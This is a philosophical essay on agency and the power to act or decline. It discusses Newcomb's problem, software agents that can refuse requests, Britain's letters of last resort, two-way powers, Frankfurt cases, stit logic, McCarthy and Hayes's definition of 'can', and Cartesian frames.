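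On this argument, you made the decision when you wrote the program. That was a decision node, a point at which an agent settles what to do. Pressing the keys is an execution node, where someone carries out what is already settled, even if it feels like deciding afresh. More generally, once an agent passes a point after which its acts can't vary, it has no decision nodes left, and a theorist should treat it as part of the environment. With a perfect predictor, you pass that point before the scan. Your real decision came the last time you thought about problems of this kind and made up your mind. If you have always praised taking one box but take both on the day, you were never really a one-boxer, and the predictor could detect that.

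The keyboard case supports this less well than it seems to. You can still press the wrong key after writing the program, which is why the organisers need a checker. You press the right keys because you don't want to start again, and you have that reason at the keyboard, just as the local manager has a reason to yield in the entry game.

Determinism causes more trouble. If it is true, the point after which a person's acts can't vary lies before their birth, so no one ever reaches a decision node. Writing the program would be an execution node, and so would making up your mind about Newcomb's problem years ago. The argument was supposed to move the decision from taking the boxes to an earlier moment, but its own rule gives no reason to stop there. The scan can't mark the moment of decision either, because it only reads your brain, and your acts were already fixed before it.

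A defender could say that human choices are not determined, so a perfect predictor of people can't exist. The rule would then apply only to things like simple computer programs, whose output a competent reader can work out. That avoids the regress, but it makes a rule for drawing decision trees depend on determinism being false.

It seems better to change what counts as fixing. The defender could say that an executor merely carries out an act if an earlier decision settled whether to do it and the executor doesn't weigh the question again. The state of the world before your birth may have fixed that you would take one box, but nobody was weighing one box against two then, so it doesn't count as an earlier decision. To find the decision, you go back from the act until you reach a point where someone compared the alternatives and the act depended on the comparison. The shareholder decided when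 placing the standing order, and someone who follows the umbrella rule half asleep decided the night before.

Constructor Theory's treatment of people gives this reply some support. It argues that if a choice requires someone to create new knowledge, a predictor can get the answer only by running a simulation that creates the same knowledge. Before that simulation, nobody could have inferred the choice from the facts. But this would apply only to a predictor that needs a full simulation. One that was right nine times out of ten might need only a questionnaire.

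The reply also defeats much of the rule's purpose. Someone who thinks the whole problem through in front of the boxes is weighing the alternatives, so she is at a decision node whether or not she has been scanned. It would be odd to say that her simulation decided and she didn't, when both went through the same steps. The amended rule therefore no longer settles Newcomb's problem, and being predictable is no longer enough to make someone part of the environment. The rule still distinguishes the standing order from the clerk, provided the clerk thinks about what she is doing. Compatibilists have their own answers to whether a deterministic program can weigh anything.

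### A delegate

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reading of the absent-minded driver, from a 1957 paper by Isbell. The forgetful decision maker could be an organisation that gives the same simple instruction to all its agents, who can't communicate with each other. The driver would then be two employees, one at each junction, both under orders to continue with probability two-thirds. An employee who can refuse the order has a choice, unlike the driver's highway or a traffic light.

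Programmers make a similar distinction between kinds of software. An object is a bundle of data together with procedures that work on it, and a procedure runs only when another part of the system calls it. Odell (2002), in *Objects and Agents Compared*, distinguishes software agents from objects, though he expects developers to use both in the same system. The magazine version, ADTmag's *Objects and Agents*, describes agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go", meaning that they can refuse a request and can start work without a call from outside.

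In one of the article's examples, each booth in a General Motors paint shop is an agent. The system posts details of unpainted vehicles where all the booths can read them, and a booth that is running out of work bids for a job. It bids more if it is already loaded with the right colour. If one booth breaks down, others take over its work without anyone drawing up a new schedule. Agents can refuse messages as part of their ordinary behaviour. Objects can also reject a message, but programmers normally treat that as an error. The standards body FIPA requires agents to handle every message they receive, but counts a refusal as handling it. Odell treats all this as a matter of degree.

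A programmed refusal seems to be just another part of the plan. Suppose the shareholder adds a line to the standing order so that it holds whenever the exchange has marked the price as doubtful. The order can now refuse a sale at 89. The plan covers four situations, since the price may or may not be below 90 and may or may not be marked. With two possible actions in each situation, sell or hold, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible plans, and the shareholder picked one of them. The order follows that plan exactly, both when it holds at an 89 marked as doubtful and when it sells at an unmarked 89.

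This can't be merely because someone can write the refusal down as a line. A person who knew the clerk well could list what she would do in every situation, including "wait if the exchange is posting faulty prices". The list would be a strategy in the descriptive sense, but it wouldn't show that she never refuses anything. Where the line came from matters more. The shareholder put the extra line into the standing order, but nobody told the clerk to wait. If she waits, she sets aside the shareholder's plan for a reason of her own.

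A paint booth that doesn't bid turns down a job from the paint shop, but it is doing exactly what its programmer specified. Odell's criterion concerns a system's independence from whoever sends it messages. Software designers have good reason to care about this, but the could-decline test depends on whether the booth could decline to follow its own program, which the criterion leaves open. The article also counts unpredictability as a form of autonomy, but that doesn't help much here. A standing order that ignored one price in ten at random would be faulty, and the shareholder would ask for a repair.

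Human delegates can refuse even when the planner has told them not to. Britain's letters of last resort are an extreme real-world case. According to Forces News, each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. ITV News' *Letter of last resort* (2016) explains that the commander must follow the letter's instructions if a nuclear attack has left the prime minister dead or out of reach. The prime minister is the planner and the commander is the executor.

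The Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2015 that the letters exist, but the government has not published the options. Pashby (2026), in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*, reports that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office admitted to holding information about them but withheld it on national security grounds. Press reports list four options: retaliate, sail to Australia, come under American command if it still exists, or "Use your own judgment".

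The commander first has to establish that the country has been destroyed. Arms Control Wonk (2007) relays the historian Peter Hennessy's account, in which the tests take several days and one of the last is whether the BBC's morning radio programme *Today* is still on the air. A machine could also check for the broadcast, so this part of the job doesn't clearly require a decision.

Obeying the letter is different because it involves a choice. The UK government states that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of its nuclear weapons, but other people have to launch them. According to a Ministry of Defence statement quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a launch takes a coordinated effort by key individuals from a crew of 150. Any of them might refuse, whatever their orders. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *It is the Trident submarine captain, not the UK PM* (2019) gives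 the captain ultimate responsibility for deciding whether turning his key is justified and lawful. The Centre is a campaign group, and the Navy might well describe the captain's position differently. But a captain with a duty to obey can still disobey, and one who has read the word "retaliate" can hardly avoid wondering whether to do it.

The prime minister faces a problem similar to Kavka's. Deterrence depends on enemies expecting retaliation, but the commander opens the letter only after deterrence has failed, when firing may achieve nothing. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, indicated in the BBC radio programme *The Human Button* that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed the country (The American Prospect, 2008). Because the letters are secret, what a prime minister writes can't change what an enemy already expects. A prime minister who wants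 to deter an attack but not to avenge one therefore has a reason to write something other than "retaliate", much as a person facing Newcomb's boxes has a reason to take both.

The option "Use your own judgment" passes the choice to the commander. It isn't a contingency plan, because it doesn't give an action for any situation, and it makes sense only if whoever carries it out can decide something. The shareholder could leave the same instruction with the clerk but couldn't enter it as a standing order.

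## What is the power to act or decline, and does agency need it?

When the price falls, the clerk can enter the sale or not, so it makes sense to tell her to use her own judgment. Many philosophers think two-way powers like this set agents apart from everything else, which has only one-way powers, such as sugar's power to dissolve in tea. The strictest form of the could-decline test requires every agent to have a two-way power.

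### One-way and two-way powers

The distinction goes back to book Theta of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Aristotle observes that heat can only make things hot, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because a doctor who understands health also understands its absence. When fire meets something it can heat, and nothing interferes, the fire must heat it. If medical knowledge worked the same way, a doctor who met a patient would make him well and ill at the same time. That is impossible, so Aristotle concludes that desire or will must determine which one the doctor produces.

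By the same reasoning, a two-way power can't be a pair of one-way powers, as Alvarez points out in *Agency and Two-way Powers* (2013). If the clerk had one power that made her sell whenever she could and another that made her hold whenever she could, then at 89 she would have to do both.

Aristotle's solution leaves less open than it may seem to, because he adds that an animal will do whichever of two things it decisively desires, given the chance. So the doctor's knowledge doesn't determine what happens to the patient, but his knowledge and desire together may. Scholars also dispute whether Aristotle was describing voluntary action in general. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on two-way powers, Kim Frost and Ian Campbell both deny that he was, and Frost thinks the account "has little to do with freedom". The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus comes closer to the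 idea that a person can choose either way, whatever she thinks best. He held that the will can choose one thing, its opposite, or neither, and needn't follow the intellect's judgment.

Declining to do something is more than not doing it. Georg Henrik von Wright, in a 1963 book on norms and action, said that someone forbears to do a thing if she can do it at the time but doesn't. So nobody can forbear to open a window that is already open, but a clerk who could sell the shares and forgets about them does forbear to sell them. Von Wright also described stronger kinds of forbearance, in which the agent knows that she can do the thing, or knows it and decides not to. "Decline" seems to fit only the kind that involves a decision.

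All of this depends on what "can" means. Alvarez follows Anthony Kenny, who distinguished ability, which is internal to the agent, from opportunity, which is external. A cook who runs out of eggs is still able to make omelettes but has no opportunity. Once she has eggs, a pan and free hands, it is up to her whether she makes one. Hearing isn't up to her in this way, because if her ears work and a sound is loud enough, she will hear it. She could block her ears, but that would be changing the conditions, not declining to hear.

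For Alvarez, human agency consists in exercising a two-way power or in doing something else by exercising one. The second clause covers accidents. If you press a button and unknowingly start a war, you had no two-way power to start the war, because you didn't know how to start one. But starting it was still your doing, because you did it by exercising your two-way power to press the button.

Helen Steward, whose 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* revived interest in the subject, draws a simpler contrast in *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. Copper sulphate has the power to dissolve in water, and her car has the power to go at 70 miles per hour. In the right conditions, copper sulphate can only dissolve and the car can only accelerate. But she can either raise her arm in the next second or not, under exactly the same conditions. The standing order is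 like the car, because when the price is 89 and the exchange is open, it can only sell.

### Steward's argument

Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers. One of her examples is Portia, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Two researchers in an Australian rainforest watched a Portia try and fail to lure another spider from the centre of its web. The Portia disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock high above the web, let herself down on a thread and ate her prey. Steward says that Portia's goal came from instinct, but that Portia settled how to reach it.

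The word "settle" is central to her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an animal acts, it settles something by acting, such as whether its leg moves now.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that something else has already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled every matter long before there were any animals.
4. So if determinism is true, no animal ever acts.

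Steward is confident that animals do act, and she concludes that determinism is false.

Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, suggests a more exact definition of settling. An action at time t settles whether p if it guarantees that p is true or that p is false, and nothing before t guarantees either. Let p be "the clerk sells at noon on Thursday". Her pressing the key at noon guarantees p. But if the state of the world a century ago, together with the laws of nature, also guarantees p, then her pressing the key doesn't settle whether p.

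Steward's conclusion goes much further than the usual incompatibilism about free choice, because it applies to a cow walking across a field and to a person absent-mindedly scratching his head. It also implies that the trading program, if it runs deterministically, is a mechanism, however well it forecasts the results of selling and holding.

### Objections and replies

Clarke's main objection is that people often use "settle" without implying anything about determinism. Suppose he wonders whether Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy, so he reads about it and talks to people who know the subject. When he makes up his mind, he settles whether he believes that Oswald acted alone. This seems true even if earlier events determined what he would come to believe, because his mind wasn't made up until then. He and the past settled the matter in different senses. Step 2 holds only if "settle" has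 the same sense throughout, and then step 1 needs an argument that acting involves settling in the sense that determinism rules out.

Steward had tried to isolate that sense by speaking of settling a matter *at a time*. In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014), she concedes that this doesn't work, since the phrase has the same two senses. She replies that the structure of the human concept of agency is an empirical question. She thinks evidence from developmental psychology suggests that children come to think of an agent as something that can move its body, has a point of view, has states such as wanting and perceiving, and settles some of its own movements in the strong sense. She doesn't claim the evidence is conclusive.

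Antony Eagle points out in *AJP Book Note* that people can give up a false assumption built into a concept and keep using the concept. Before Darwin, people who called an animal well adapted assumed that somebody had adapted it. When biologists found that nobody had, they dropped the assumption and went on calling animals well adapted. Eagle expects the same to happen with agency: if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in a cow, people would still say that cows act. This seems right, and it leaves Steward with a difficult choice. If "acting" means settling in the strong sense, then watching cows doesn't show that they act. If it means what people can see cows doing, then as far as anyone can tell, acting is compatible with determinism.

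Other critics accept much of what Steward says about agency but not her conclusion about determinism. She spends much of her book attacking the standard account of action as behaviour with the right mental causes. Boxer (2013), in *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism*, finds the attack convincing but thinks other kinds of compatibilism survive it. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, is inclined to agree that she had only one kind in mind. Alvarez doesn't choose between compatibilism and incompatibilism. She needs only some version of compatibilism on which it is really up to the agent whether to act, and she cites Kenny and Christian List as having defended one.

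Frost objects that the idea of a two-way power may not make sense. He starts from the common assumption that a power is defined by what it is a power to do. If one description covers both ways of exercising a two-way power, the power is really one-way, just as being able to cry on any day of the week doesn't give anyone a seven-way power to cry. If no single description covers both, there are two one-way powers. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, replies that a two-way power doesn't have two ways of being exercised. For example, singing is the only way to exercise the power to sing. That power is two-way because a singer who has everything she needs to sing can either sing or not.

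This answers the dilemma, but the answer depends entirely on what counts as having everything she needs. Frost himself, drawing on Aristotle, holds that desire determines which way a two-way power goes without being one of the conditions for exercising it. Two-way powers could then exist in a deterministic world. Steward asks why desire should be treated differently from other conditions. A doctor might have bouts of anxiety so severe that he can't work, although he has forgotten none of his medicine. If being calm is a condition for exercising his skill, wanting to treat the patient looks like a condition too. But if desire is a condition, meeting all the conditions may guarantee that he treats the patient, which would make his power one-way by Steward's definition.

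### Frankfurt's case

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and he is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will ensure, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain, that Jones decides to do it and does it. In fact, Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to intervene.

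In Steward's version, Jones kills Smith with an axe. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, because Black would have made him do it otherwise. But Black played no part in what happened, and Jones seems as much to blame as he would be if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that the principle is false.

Frankfurt's conclusion is about blame, and a person can act without being to blame. *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints* (Tamburro, 2014) gives an example in which Harry, a psychiatric patient, grabs the arm of his nurse, Tom, who is cutting a steak, and drives the knife into Dick. Harry stabbed Dick but may not be to blame, depending on his condition. Tom didn't stab anyone but may be to blame for failing to watch Harry. So Frankfurt could be right about moral responsibility without refuting the could-decline test, which is about agency. But Jones also seems clearly to act,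 which is a problem for the test.

Alvarez and Steward reply that Jones could have declined to act, although he couldn't have prevented Smith's death at his hands. In a simpler case, the exchange's software enters the shareholder's sale at noon if the clerk hasn't done it by then. The sale will go through whatever the clerk does, but she can still decline to enter it. In Frankfurt's case, the backup works through Jones's body. If Black had taken over, Jones's arms would have swung the axe, but on this view Jones would not have been acting. Steward compares his role to that of the axe. She distinguishes killing by acting, which Jones could have avoided, from merely being a cause of someone's death, which he could not.

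This might not save the principle Frankfurt originally attacked. John Martin Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they could be what makes a person responsible. Jones's only alternative to killing Smith of his own accord was for Black to make him do it, and it is odd to blame Jones for not taking that alternative. A flicker may be enough for agency, though, because the test is only whether Jones could have declined to act.

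The reply relies on the claim that Black can't make Jones decide. Alvarez thinks that stimulating someone's brain can produce a brain event or a movement, but that it begs the question to call the result the person's choice. Someone who thinks a decision is a brain event with the right causes and effects will not accept this. They will say that if Black's equipment is good enough, it can produce a real decision, and then Jones would have decided to kill Smith either way.

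Robert Kane and David Widerker object to the case for another reason, asking how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes that at least this decision is determined, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is to blame. If the sign only makes the decision likely, Jones can still surprise Black by deciding the other way. Philosophers have since designed more elaborate cases to avoid this problem, but they still dispute whether any succeeds.

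John Locke gave an older example, which has no intervener like Black. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes up and gladly stays, not knowing that he can't leave. Locke called his staying voluntary but not free. Alvarez places the man's agency in his choosing to stay. He could have chosen to leave, perhaps just by trying the door, though he would not have got out. Her answer is plausible, but it makes the could-decline test harder to apply, because an observer would have to know what the man could have chosen as well as what he could have done.

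### Luther and the drowning child

Martin Luther, called on in 1521 to recant his writings, is supposed to have said "Here I stand, I can do no other." Dennett used the example in the 1980s to argue that responsibility doesn't depend on having been able to do otherwise. He took Luther to mean that his conscience made recanting impossible. Whether or not Luther was exaggerating, he was not trying to avoid responsibility for his stand. Dennett also said that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and he saw no reason to think that this made his refusal any less his own.

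Luther's famous words, "Here I stand, I can do no other," may be a later addition. Alvarez notes that they don't appear in witnesses' records, in which Luther says that he cannot and will not recant, because it is neither safe nor right to go against conscience. She thinks that he was unwilling rather than unable, since he knew how to recant and had the opportunity. Similarly, a relative who says that she can't put you up for the night usually means that it would be very inconvenient. Luther's reason was much weightier, but he too could have done what he refused to do.

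She treats people who act under threat or from addiction in the same way. Someone who signs a confession to escape violence still chooses to sign, though he may not be to blame. Addicts sometimes stop suddenly, which suggests that they were already able to stop.

Alvarez also considers a mother who runs into a burning house to save her children and, it seems, couldn't have held back. She would have stayed outside if someone had told her that going in would make the children more likely to die. Alvarez infers that the mother was able to hold back all along and only lacked a motive. This inference needs more support, because the standing order would also have acted differently in different circumstances. Alvarez rejects versions of compatibilism that define a two-way power by what the agent would do if something else were different, because she thinks they turn it into a one-way power. She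 could reply that what the mother would have done is only evidence of her ability, not a definition of it. But then she needs to explain why the same kind of evidence doesn't show that the standing order has this ability too.

Susan Wolf, in work from 1980 and 1990, argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. She imagines two equally good swimmers, each of whom sees a child struggling in the water and swims out to save it. One could have done otherwise and the other could not, because she sees so clearly that the child needs her. Wolf thinks they deserve equal praise.

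Wolf is writing about responsibility, but her second swimmer may be the hardest case for the could-decline test. The swimmer sees the child, understands what is needed, and swims out on purpose. It would be strange to deny that she is an agent because she is too good a person to watch a child drown. Alvarez is willing to say that if someone really can't lie, her not lying isn't an instance of agency, just as not speaking Dutch isn't one for someone who doesn't know the language. That answer is much less believable for the swimmer, because she does something.

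Steward could say that the swimmer still settles exactly when she dives in and which stroke she uses. Michael Garnett describes a case that challenges this answer. A villain called Crazy Singer will kill your family unless you press a button at a particular moment. You have overwhelming reason to press it then, so it is hard to see how your agency could depend on a chance that you won't. Steward first thought it was enough that you settle the details of the movement. Then she imagined a Singer who specifies every detail, and a person with such good control that she can always comply. It seemed wrong to her that this person would stop being an agent merely because she was less clumsy than everyone else.

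Her new answer is that you still have to take care to get the movement right, and that the possibility of failing is what matters. If a machine moved your finger for you, there would be nothing for you to get right, and the movement would no longer be your action. This explains well why pressing the button is something you do, but it doesn't help the could-decline test much, because failing to press a button isn't declining to press it. The swimmer might fail because she gets a cramp, but that doesn't mean she could choose to leave the child.

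It seems, then, that a particular act doesn't need an alternative that the agent could have chosen. Wolf's swimmer can still decline other things, such as a second helping or an invitation to swim on a cold day. A defender of the test may therefore be able to keep a weaker requirement, that an agent must be the kind of thing that often has such options, even if it sometimes has none. The test would then help to classify the clerk and the standing order, but it couldn't by itself show who acted on Thursday.

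### The radium atom

A radium atom may or may not decay in the next second, and according to the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom or its surroundings fixes which. The atom therefore meets the proposed test for a two-way power, that both outcomes are possible even when everything else stays the same. But an atom that doesn't decay hasn't declined to, so meeting the test isn't enough for having the power to act or decline.

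In her 2012 book, Steward accepted that radium has a two-way power, but in her 2020 article she calls this a mistake. Water in a bowl has the power, at noon, to start dissolving salt at noon, because somebody could make that happen by adding salt then. Nobody can make radium emit a particle at exactly noon. Radium has a general power to emit particles, but she argues that an emission at noon is just a random event that happened at that moment, not the exercise of a power to emit a particle at noon. She still says that the radium settles something when it decays, so by her own account settling something isn't enough for agency.

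The clerk has to differ from both the water and the radium. If the shareholder's instruction and a price of 89 guaranteed that she would sell, she would be like the water when someone adds salt. If nothing about her or her circumstances explained why she sold, she would be like the radium. Incompatibilists often say there is a third possibility, in which the outcome is neither inevitable nor random because she chooses it. But this helps only if they can say what choosing involves besides the absence of a guarantee.

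One suggestion is that the atom lacks control. It doesn't guide its decay, whereas someone who presses a button at the right moment watches the clock and moves her finger carefully. But the control has to extend to whether something happens, not just how it happens. Suppose an engineer connects a thermostat to a speck of radium, so that the thermostat starts on a cold morning only if an atom has decayed in the last minute. Once it starts, it keeps the room at exactly 19 degrees. The thermostat has an open alternative and controls the temperature well, but on mornings when it stays off, it hasn't declined to heat the room.

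That suggests also requiring an agent to act for reasons. The clerk sells because it is her job, and might hold because the price looks wrong. This would exclude the atom and the thermostat, but it may exclude too much. Steward points out that people constantly scratch their ears and cross their legs without any purpose, and she counts these movements as actions. Reasons also tend to close off alternatives. In Steward's example, Joe is deciding whether to leave a miserable bedsit and move in with his girlfriend, and he has every reason to go. She agrees that his reasons should determine what he concludes, and insists only that they needn't determine exactly when he decides. That leaves Joe an alternative, but people who say he could have stayed mean more than that he could have decided a few seconds earlier or later.

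The third suggestion is a grasp of the alternatives. Aristotle's doctor knows what it would be to make the patient ill, and von Wright's strongest kind of forbearance requires the agent to know what she is leaving undone. Declining seems to need this grasp, since nobody can turn down an offer without recognising it, at least dimly, as an offer. It needn't involve language. A dog that leaves a sausage alone while its owner is watching, and eats it once she has gone, seems to have some grasp of both possibilities. But such a grasp isn't enough either, because the man in Locke's room understood what leaving would be and still couldn't leave.

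Acting and declining may therefore have different requirements. Acting may require only control over one's own movements, which the spider, the ear-scratcher and the swimmer all have. Declining also requires an alternative, some grasp of it, and control over which option is taken. Incompatibilists add that the alternative must be possible even with the whole past held fixed. Suppose two clerks both notice that the price looks wrong, think about waiting, and decide to sell. They differ only in that earlier events determined the first clerk's decision but left a small chance that the second would wait. The incompatibilist says that only the second could have declined. But her decision differs only in being undetermined, as the decay of a radium atom is, and it is hard to see how that gives her any more control over the sale.

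## How can "it had another option" be defined exactly?

Both clerks thought about waiting, but only the second had any chance of doing it. Logicians and computer scientists have defined "option" exactly in several ways, and the first clerk had the option to wait under some of these definitions but not others.

### Seeing to it that

In the 1980s, Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed stit logic, named after the initials of "seeing to it that", for sentences such as "the clerk sees to it that the sale goes through". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, gives refraining as one reason for wanting such a logic. Davidson treats actions as events, and events, unlike sentences, have no negations. Explaining "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" requires putting one sentence about what Jones does inside another, which stit logic allows.

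The logic starts with a tree of moments that branches towards the future, like a game tree. A history is one path through the tree, from the beginning of time to the end. If the future is not open, there is just one history (Müller 2014, *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*).

An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories through that moment into groups. The groups don't overlap, and every history belongs to one of them. By choosing, the agent settles which group the actual history will be in, and chance or other agents settle the rest. Let H be the set of histories through the moment, and let Choice(h) be the group that contains the history h. In the deliberative version of the logic, which John Horty and Belnap set out in *The deliberative stit*, the agent sees to it that P on the history h if and only if:

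1. P is true on every history in Choice(h), and
2. P is false on at least one history in H.

The first condition requires the agent's choice to guarantee P, and the second requires that P was not already settled. Brian Chellas proposed an operator in 1969 that had nothing like the second condition, and it implied that every agent sees to whatever must be so. If it is bound to rain, for example, a student sees to it that it rains whether she studies or not. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, Chellas (1992) found this consequence hard to believe, though he disagreed with Belnap and Perloff about the remedy.

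The second condition builds something very close to the could-decline test into the definition. An agent whose choices form only one group, which Chellas calls a Hobson's choice, can't see to it that anything happens, because whatever that group guarantees was already settled. So Wolf's second swimmer, who couldn't have stayed on the bank, doesn't see to it that she swims out. Someone who thinks she is clearly an agent will take this as a reason to doubt the definition. And because the definition nearly includes the could-decline test, a defender of the test can't cite it as independent support.

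Suppose that at noon on Thursday the clerk and a colleague both have the shareholder's instruction. Each can enter the sale or wait, so four histories pass through that moment. If both enter the sale, the exchange ignores the duplicate.

| | Colleague enters the sale | Colleague waits |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk enters the sale | h₁: sale | h₂: sale |
| Clerk waits | h₃: sale | h₄: no sale |

The clerk's choices are the two rows, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. On h₁ and h₂ she sees to it that the sale goes through, because her choice guarantees it and there is no sale on h₄. On h₃ the sale also goes through, but she doesn't see to it, because her waiting didn't rule out h₄.

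If we add software that enters the sale when neither of them does, all four histories contain a sale, so nobody sees to it that the sale goes through, even if the clerk enters it on purpose. She still sees to it that she enters it herself. This fits Alvarez and Steward's reply to Frankfurt, in which the agent keeps an alternative to acting but not to the result. It fits ordinary speech less well, since most people would say the clerk had sold the shares.

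Stit logicians also require that different agents' simultaneous choices be independent, meaning that every combination of them is possible. The table meets this requirement because it has a history in every cell. Two copies of a deterministic program that get the same inputs at the same time would not meet it, so a stit logician couldn't treat them as two agents with two choices each.

### Refraining

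Not seeing to something isn't always refraining from it, because nobody refrains from making it rain. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes on the logic, gives two equivalent definitions of refraining. Let DP mean "the agent sees to it that P". On the first definition, an agent refrains if DP is false but could have been true. On the second, she refrains if she sees to it that she doesn't see to it that P (D¬DP). On both definitions, the clerk refrains on h₃ and h₄.

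The equivalence also gives a short proof that refraining from refraining is the same as doing. Belnap called this the Refref conjecture, as he explains in *Before refraining*. It is a theorem in the deliberative version. Here ◇ means "on at least one history through this moment", and RP is short for D¬DP, "the agent refrains from seeing to it that P".

1. DP has the same truth value on every history in a group, because either the group guarantees P or it doesn't. So if DP is false, the agent's choice guarantees that it is false. Therefore RP is true exactly when DP is false and ◇DP is true.
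2. By the same reasoning, the agent refrains from refraining exactly when RP is false and ◇RP is true.
3. Suppose she refrains from refraining. Since ◇RP is true, ◇DP is true as well. If DP were false, RP would be true by step 1, but it isn't. So DP is true.
4. Conversely, suppose DP is true. Then RP is false. Also, P is false on some history, and on that history DP is false while ◇DP is still true, so RP is true there. That makes ◇RP true, so she refrains from refraining.

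Ruhr-Universität Bochum's notes also prove that an agent is able to see to something exactly when she is able to refrain from seeing to it, so every such ability is by definition a two-way power.

Being able to refrain is weaker than having control. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) defines control as being able to see to something and also able to see to its opposite. The clerk can refrain from selling by waiting, but she can't see to it that there is no sale, because her colleague may enter one. Declining seems to need only the ability to refrain, since a person who turns down a job has declined it even if somebody else then takes it.

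However, refraining in this sense doesn't require a decision. Like the weakest of von Wright's kinds of forbearance, it includes a clerk who forgets to act. The definition requires that the agent had an alternative, as declining does, but not that the agent was aware of it.

It also concerns a single moment, so it suits brief actions like pressing a key better than extended ones like crossing a street. Müller's *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action* extends the logic to actions in progress by linking agency, ability and refraining to the agent's current strategy. This lets the logic represent contingency plans.

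### McCarthy and Hayes on what a machine can do

If determinism is true, only one history passes through each moment, and nobody ever sees to anything in the deliberative sense. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a deterministic program to decide by comparing the things it can do, so *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) defines "can" in a way that doesn't require an open future.

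They treat the world as a system of parts that send signals to each other. A part can produce a result if, with its output wires disconnected, some sequence of signals sent along them from outside would eventually produce that result, even if the part itself would not have sent those signals. In symbols, let p be the part, s the starting situation, and Sₚ the system with p's outputs disconnected. Then can(p, π, s) is true if and only if some sequence of signals in place of p's outputs would take Sₚ from s to a state where the condition π holds.

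Their example has three parts, which it helps to call a driver, a counter and a booster. The counter starts at 0. At each step it adds the driver's signal and twice the booster's signal:

c(t + 1) = c(t) + d(t) + 2b(t).

The driver sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, and the booster always sends 0. The counter therefore reads 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, never 1. If we disconnect the driver and send 1 at the first step instead, the counter goes from 0 to 1. So the driver can bring the counter to 1, although it never will.

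The booster can't. If you disconnect only the booster, the driver still sends 2 at the first step. The counter then jumps to at least 2, and no signal in the system can lower it.

McCarthy and Hayes also consider systems that receive signals from outside. One version of "can" requires a single sequence of outputs that works whatever signals come in. Another lets the outputs depend on the inputs, so it requires only that some contingency plan, such as the umbrella rule, would work. In both versions, what a part can do depends on its place in the system rather than on what the part itself is like.

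This gives odd results for people, because the answer depends on where you disconnect them. If you disconnect a person at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If you disconnect him where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. But he can ride a unicycle without having learned, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. If you replace only its signals, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it.

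Even that doesn't explain why someone might say "I cannot go without saying goodbye" because a child would be hurt. Luther's "I can do no other" seems similar. A theorist could keep narrowing the notion of "can" until people can do only what they actually do, but then it would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion of "can", and that people use different ones for different purposes.

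McCarthy and Hayes argue that the usual division of the world into people and things is objectively better than its rivals, so a theorist can't get any answer at all by choosing how to divide the world. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people. The other sees two things, one made of all the heads and the other of all the bodies. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, especially once the meeting is over. McCarthy and Hayes add that very few systems can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, and that it would be very unusual for a system to split this neatly in two different ways.

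That is a good reason to treat the clerk and the exchange as separate parts, but it helps less in separating the clerk's will from the rest of her brain, or a program's forecasting from its final comparison. People are most likely to disagree about whether something could have declined when they have to draw those internal boundaries.

### Cartesian frames

A third approach uses a table instead of a tree or wires. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame as a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, which are the rows of the table. E is the set of possible states of the environment, which are the columns. The dot is a function that gives the world a·e that results from option a in state e, which is the entry in row a and column e.

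The definition of control comes from *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant 2020), an earlier talk with the same title. Let S be a set of worlds, such as all those in which you have an umbrella.

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S. In symbols, there is an a in A such that a·e ∈ S for every e in E.
- The agent can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S. In symbols, there is an a in A such that a·e ∉ S for every e in E.
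- The agent controls S if it can do both.

Garrabrant's first example is someone who decides whether to take an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

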